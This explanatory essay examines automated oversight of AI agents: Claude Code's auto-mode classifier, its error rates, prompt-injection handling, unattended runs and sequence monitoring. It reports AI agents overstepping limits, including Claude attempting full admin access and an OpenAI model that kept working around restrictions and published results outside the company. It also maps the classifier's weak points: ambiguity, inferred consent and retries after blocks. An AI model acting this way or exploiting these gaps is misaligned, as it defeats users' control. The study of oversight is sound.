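In auto mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving each action and skipping all checks. It became the default in August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, and later on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most other Claude apps, so many people who don't program now rely on it too. The published test results cover only Claude Code.

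According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness first applies the user's permission rules, then allows most reading and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. The classifier reviews only what remains, mainly shell commands and network requests. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, since such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

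To judge an action, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except searches and file reads. The harness withholds the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to approve an unauthorized action, and the results of tool calls, because they may contain a prompt injection. If a web page tells the agent to upload the hotel's guest list, the classifier doesn't receive the page's text, but it can still detect that the manager didn't ask for the upload.

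The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. When Anthropic tested other inputs, the classifier did worse if it also received the agent's explanations and tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed at systems outside those the user trusts. These include mass deletion in cloud storage, releasing software to customers and merging code that no human has approved. The user can clear most of these blocks by requesting the exact action. For example, Anthropic says that a request to clean up a project doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite its shared version history, but a request to overwrite the history of a particular branch does. The block on leaking data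 is a hard block, which no request can clear in auto mode.

The classifier also enforces limits the user states in conversation, such as an instruction to wait for review before releasing anything. It reads these limits from the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes it, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always hold.

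### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, usually with the name of the rule the action broke. The harness adds an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to grant full administrative control. Anthropic says that in this case and two others, Claude either found a safer way or asked the user.

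After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually makes one more attempt instead of interrupting the user. The user can also open a list of refused actions and allow Claude to retry one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who always wants to be asked about a certain action can write a rule for it, which applies before the classifier runs.

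Users may find it hard to tell what an agent has learned from a refusal. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with a different approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. An automated refusal could leave the user with the same doubt.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about an action only if the first flags it. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

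| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

As with unprompted offers of help, the number of mistakes depends on how common the real cases are. The next table applies the rates for both stages to 1,000 actions that reach the classifier.

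| Dangerous actions among the 1,000 | Correctly blocked | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
| 50 | 41.5 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 92% |

With ten dangerous actions, the first stage alone would miss 0.7 of them on average but block 84 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through about one more dangerous action and reduces false alarms by 80. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra missed action does, since it could delete a scratch file or the hotel's bookings.

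A person as inattentive as the testers would catch, on average, 1.4 of the ten dangerous actions. Someone who read every request carefully might well do better than the classifier. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person and recommends human review for high-stakes systems.

The 17% figure is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In later tests, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

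Results from real use also favour auto mode, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with much worse results. The researchers gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks and examined 253 actions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the others. At those rates, with ten dangerous actions among 1,000, it would miss eight and raise 196 false alarms. More than half the actions in the test exceeded the agent's authority, which is unusual, and the session ran on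 an older model. But the classifier does seem to be weakest when there is ambiguity. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred the user's consent, for example from approval of a similar action earlier.

### When no user is present

Auto mode is especially attractive for work that nobody watches. An engineer at Gusto, a company featured in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses it for unattended jobs such as compiling daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira. About 10% of his team's sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal.

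During an unattended run, nobody is available to step in after repeated blocks. Anthropic's original account of auto mode said that Claude Code ended the run at that point. According to the current *Permission modes* documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A few false alarms therefore no longer end an overnight run, but an agent heading in the wrong direction also gets more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of five would succeed 61% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one attempt will probably block similar ones.

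Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, which removes some of the pauses that Anthropic called an important kind of oversight in its autonomy study. The manager couldn't answer a question at three in the morning, but the agent could leave that part of the job unfinished instead of guessing.

The classifier also has less evidence of what the user wants. It checks an action against the user's messages, and an unattended job may have only a standing instruction. An instruction from the manager to prepare for the next day's arrivals, for example, does not authorize a refund. Anthropic's classifier treats anything the agent decides by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This suits proactive agents, since otherwise an agent could invent a task and treat it as permission. But many useful actions must then wait for the user, perhaps in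 an approval inbox like LangChain's.

Subagents could weaken this protection, because a subagent receives its task from the main agent rather than the user. The classifier would treat that task as a user's request and everything in it as authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier review the task before the subagent starts, check each of the subagent's actions, and review the finished work.

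Soldani points out that scheduled cloud jobs combine automated approval with access to every account the user has connected. A job that only compiles notes is safer if it is connected only to the accounts it reads.

### Harm from a sequence of permitted actions

Some harm can't be seen by looking at one action at a time. Suppose the hotel's agent saves a guest list in a shared folder for the receptionist. An hour later it invites a printing firm to the same folder to collect a brochure. Each step is reasonable, but together they give the firm the guests' names and addresses.

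*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time can't reveal such a result, and that a full log reveals it only to a reviewer who pieces the steps together. The paper tests a review screen that restates what the user wanted and shows the steps' combined effect. People who used it understood the situation better and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence in a log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference. In the hotel's case, such a screen would show that the invitation gives the printing firm access to the guest list.

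OpenAI met this problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to share its results only on Slack but published them outside the company. In another, it took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access to the model.

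Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This still depends on human approval, but the user receives far fewer requests than if she had to approve every step.

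OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's tests because OpenAI published neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions in the replay. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring across all stages of training.

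Auto mode's classifier also receives earlier tool calls, but it mainly checks whether the user has authorized the next action. A monitor that reviews the whole sequence assesses what the actions are leading to, which takes more computation. In a run of 1,000 actions, a monitor that rereads everything after each action has to process about 500,000 entries. If it checks only after every 50 actions, it processes 10,500, but up to 49 actions can pass between checks. OpenAI doesn't say how often its monitor runs.

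### Oversight before, during and after an action

A user can approve an action beforehand, have software review it during the run, or inspect the results afterwards. Each method can prevent different kinds of harm.

| Method | Delay to the work | Main cost | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Seconds if the user is present, days if not | The user's attention | Any harm the user can recognize from the request, including irreversible harm |
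| Automated review of each action | Usually short | Computing power and some blocked work | Irreversible harm that the classifier recognizes |
| Monitoring of the sequence | None unless it pauses the run | More computing power | Later steps, once a pattern becomes visible |
| Logs and samples | None | A reviewer's time | Repeats of the mistake, and further damage from it |
| Undo | None until somebody needs it | Storing earlier versions | Lasting damage to files and records |

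Approval in advance is most valuable for actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is few enough for a person to read properly. Nearly half of those calls came from software work, so an agent that answers a hotel's guests would probably have a higher share. The harness also has to recognize which actions are irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, to help people decide where to look closely.

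Approving a plan also reduces the number of requests, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans. But an agent may need to depart from its plan when it finds something unexpected. Similarly, permission rules that users write in advance may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes. Automated review is useful for these unforeseen actions, and a sandbox limits the damage from commands that the review wrongly allows.

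Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is too late to prevent a serious mistake, and if the reviewer reads only a random 5% of the agent's emails, a single disastrous email has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. A repeated mistake would have to occur 59 times for the reviewer to have a 95% chance of seeing it. It makes more sense to review all messages to outsiders and all refused actions, and to sample the rest. Claude Code can export its permission decisions as logs, and Soldani explains that an identifier links each event to the prompt that led to it, so the reviewer can reconstruct everything that followed from one instruction.

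Undo works well for a deleted file but not for a leaked one. If the printing firm has already downloaded the guest list, the manager can only remove its access, ask it to delete the copy and warn her guests. Checking the log every morning lets her do this sooner than waiting for a guest to complain.

### When one model reviews another

Auto mode's classifier may share the errors of the agent it reviews, because both are Claude models. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models used as judges can favour outputs like their own. The "CEO" in Project Vend, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, showed a similar weakness.

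Anthropic's design addresses part of this objection by giving the classifier different information from the agent. The classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it, and a prompt injection in a web page doesn't reach it directly. But both models can still misread the same request. If the manager asks for the guest records to be tidied up, both the agent and the classifier may take this as permission to delete old bookings. Anthropic's analysis of the classifier's misses points to this kind of error, in which the classifier mistakes a vague request for consent.

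Some evidence suggests that a reviewing model catches errors made by its own company's agent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex ran it with full access, and in 5.83% with Codex's automated review. If the reviewer had shared all the agent's errors, it would have stopped none of these attacks. But Codex combines the reviewing model with fixed rules and a sandbox, according to Barbaste and colleagues, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. The test provides little evidence about Claude's classifier, since attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it.

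Backslash Security answers the objection by comparing the classifier with the person it replaces, who approves 93% of requests. It calls this a low standard but the real one. Anthropic's experiment supports the comparison. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. An inattentive person therefore adds little to the classifier, though the experiment doesn't show how much a careful person would add.
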